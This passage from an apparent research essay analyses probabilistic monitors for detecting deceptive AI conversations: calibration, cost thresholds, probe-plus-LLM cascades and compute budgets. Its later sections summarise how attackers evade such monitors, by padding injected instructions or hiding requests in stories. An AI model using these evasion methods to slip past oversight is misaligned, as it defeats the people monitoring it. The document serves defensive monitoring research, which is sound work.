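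A probabilistic monitor could instead model a hidden state, "the model is being deceptive", that switches on occasionally and tends to persist. The developer would use labelled conversations to estimate how often the state switches on and how long it lasts. Alternatively, the developer could combine the tokens' scores using any reasonable rule and then calibrate the final score on held-out data.

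### Why a new scale doesn't improve detection

The main objection to inclusion probabilities is that they may only rescale a score the monitor already has. If the rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, AUROC and recall at a given false-positive rate stay the same.

For a feature that overlaps with no other, the objection is correct. If the feature has a strength of 1 when active, and its dot product with the vector is a, then:

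log-odds that it is active = prior log-odds + (a − 0.5) / σ²

The right-hand side always increases with a, so the inclusion probability ranks tokens in the same order as the dot product. Its only advantage over an SAE's output is that it avoids ties at zero, and using the raw scores would avoid them too.

Better detection requires information that the single raw score lacks, and explaining away is one source of it. In the two-feature example, the vectors (0.9, 0.3) and (0.9, −0.6) had the same dot product with "deception" but inclusion probabilities of 0.07 and 0.35. Suppose a test set has 100 tokens with each vector, and "deception" is active on 7 of the first hundred and 35 of the second. The dot product gives all 200 tokens the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. Using the inclusion probability instead raises the AUROC to 0.71.

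Joint probabilities can also help when an alarm requires two features to be active on the same token. If each has an inclusion probability of 0.5, the probability that both are active could be anything from 0 to 0.5, and the separate probabilities alone can't narrow that range.

The objection also applies only to one score at a time. Once a monitor adds up scores from several tokens, changing the scale of each score can change the order of the totals. Take two ten-token responses, and a feature with a base rate of 0.01 and a noise variance of 0.1. In response A, one token has a dot product of 1.3 and the rest have 0. In response B, all ten have 0.4. The raw totals are 1.3 and 4.0, so B ranks higher. The inclusion probabilities add up to 0.97 for A and 0.04 for B, because a dot product of 0.4 is more likely to be noise. (Taking the maximum would also rank A first, but it would ignore moderate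 evidence that builds up over several tokens.)

A classifier trained on labelled examples can make the same gains without sparse coding, by learning to lower the deception score when "fiction" is strong or to ignore small dot products. A fair test would therefore compare inclusion probabilities with a trained classifier that takes all the raw scores as input. The probabilistic method is most likely to do better where labels are scarce, because its explaining away relies on the dictionary and the base rates and needs no examples of deception.

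### What calibration is still good for

Even if calibration doesn't improve detection, it lets the developer calculate the threshold from the costs of errors. If the cost of a needless review rises from 1 to 3, the threshold moves from 0.02 to 3/53, or 0.057, and the developer needs no new labels. With an uncalibrated score, the developer can instead search labelled data for the threshold with the lowest total cost, as *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes. That works well for one set of costs, but the developer has to repeat the search whenever the costs or the base rate change.

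The probabilities don't have to be accurate everywhere. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, point out that a cost cutoff works as long as each case's score falls on the same side of it as the true probability. They add that an uncertain base rate widens the range over which calibration matters. If deception might be half or twice as common as the developer assumed, the right cutoff on the original scale could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.04. The invented monitor therefore needs accurate probabilities in that range, but it makes little difference if a stated 0.9 should be 0.7.

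Even for this narrow check, a developer would need to label about 3,000 conversations with a stated probability of 0.02 to confirm that such conversations are deceptive 2% of the time, give or take half a percentage point.

### Sending ambiguous cases to slower inference

Calibrated probabilities can also show which conversations are worth more computation. Suppose a second stage could classify any conversation correctly. Without it, the monitor's expected loss is the smaller of pm and (1 − p)c. This loss peaks at 0.98 at the cutoff and falls to 0.1 at p = 0.9 and 0.005 at p = 0.0001. If running the second stage adds a loss of 0.01 per conversation, it is worth using for probabilities between 0.0002 and 0.99. A real second stage makes mistakes, so the useful range would be narrower.

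Developers already build monitors in stages, though with a dense probe as the first stage and a language model as the second. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie and colleagues run a probe on every conversation, send those with the most uncertain results to a language model, and average the two outputs. The combination did better than either part alone at a range of computing budgets. The paper presents this as the first such cascade for monitoring.

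They measured uncertainty by how close a score's rank was to the median. That makes sense if about half the conversations are high-stakes. If one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive, the median conversation is almost certainly honest, and the ambiguous cases are near the top of the ranking. Their probes' probabilities were also consistently too low. That doesn't affect the ranking, but a monitor with a cost-based cutoff would skip cases it should review.

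Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Their monitor clears prompts that score below the lower one, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide.

To set a threshold, they gave the rate of false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks. Because these weights apply to error rates rather than individual errors, they also reflect how rare attacks are. Even if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm (m = 50), weighting false alarms ten to one is right when about one prompt in 500 is an attack.

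Anthropic ran its monitor at a larger scale, in a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The monitor scored conversations without blocking them. Its probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05% of all traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report that the monitor used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run their earlier full classifier on everything.

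How much a second stage adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the invented monitor sends all 10,089 alarms to a second stage that confirms 90% of the real ones, at a cost of 0.01 each:

| False alarms the second stage confirms | Needless reviews | Missed cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 19 | 1,151 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 19 | 2,051 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 19 | 6,051 |

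In the last row, the two-stage monitor again costs more than no monitor. Using slower sparse inference as the second stage could lead to this result, because it repeats any mistake that comes from the dictionary or a feature's label. A separate classifier is less likely to. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, and that combining the probe with a classifier worked best.

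### The price of slower inference

Slower inference also takes more computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the computation for a dense probe and for a small language model, and we can estimate it for sparse coding in the same way. The table is for activation vectors with 4,096 numbers and a dictionary of 16,384 features.

| Method | Operations per token |
|---|---|
| Dense probe on all 46 layers of a model | 0.0004 billion |
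| One SAE encoder pass | 0.13 billion |
| Ten rounds of iterative inference, as in BeFOND | 2.7 billion |
| Language model with 4 billion parameters | 8 billion |
| 200 rounds of FISTA | 54 billion |

FISTA on the full dictionary would take almost seven times as much computation as having a small language model read the conversation. If only 1% of conversations went to the second stage, average computation would fall to 0.54 billion operations per token, about four encoder passes. The system would also have to either store the activation vectors (about 4 megabytes for 500 tokens) until it decided which conversations to escalate, or run the model again.

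A shortlist would help more. Running the 200 rounds on 500 plausible features instead of all 16,384 takes 1.6 billion operations per token. The developer would again have to add the safety features by hand to avoid false zeros.

Another option is to append a question to the text, such as whether it contains violence, and train a dense probe on the model's activations after the question. Tillman and Mossing tested this method and recommend it when there is computation to spare, because it needed fewer labels than the alternatives and generalised well. Slower sparse inference would be worth using in the second stage only if it performed better with a similar amount of computation.

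### Probabilities that are right only on average

A monitor's probabilities can be calibrated across all its traffic but wrong for each kind of conversation within it. The detector from Abbasi and colleagues with an AUROC of 0.879 flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions, but 39% of harmless sessions designed to resemble attacks. If 2% of sessions were attacks, an alarm would mean a 7.6% chance of an attack with the test's mix of harmless sessions, 11.7% with only ordinary ones, and 3.9% with only lookalikes. If alarms were worth reviewing only above a 5% chance of an attack, the average would justify reviewing every alarm, even though alarms among the lookalikes would fall below that cutoff.

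Attackers make this worse because they look for inputs with low stated probabilities. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the planted instructions, the same detector's recall fell from 77% to 3%. They tested only the detector's scores, so the padded attacks might not have worked on the agent. Kramár and colleagues had a language model hide cyberattack requests inside stories. Their chosen probe missed 42% of these, compared with 9% of ordinary attack requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of the hidden requests. A second stage therefore offers some protection, but an attacker can avoid it by keeping the first stage's probability low enough.

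The usual calibration measures would barely change under such an attack. Suppose the invented monitor gives 900,000 conversations a probability of 0.00001, so about nine should be deceptive. If 100 attackers find wording that puts their conversations in this group, the true rate is 12 times the stated rate. The expected calibration error rises by only about 0.0001, but the missed cases produce a loss of 5,000, the same as having no monitor in the original example.

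Human reviewers checking at random would have to read about 8,000 of these conversations to find one deceptive one. Sending a random 1% of the group to the second stage would be cheaper. At the earlier prices and a 1% error rate, it would cost 90 in computation and about 90 in needless reviews, and the sample would include one of the attacks on average.
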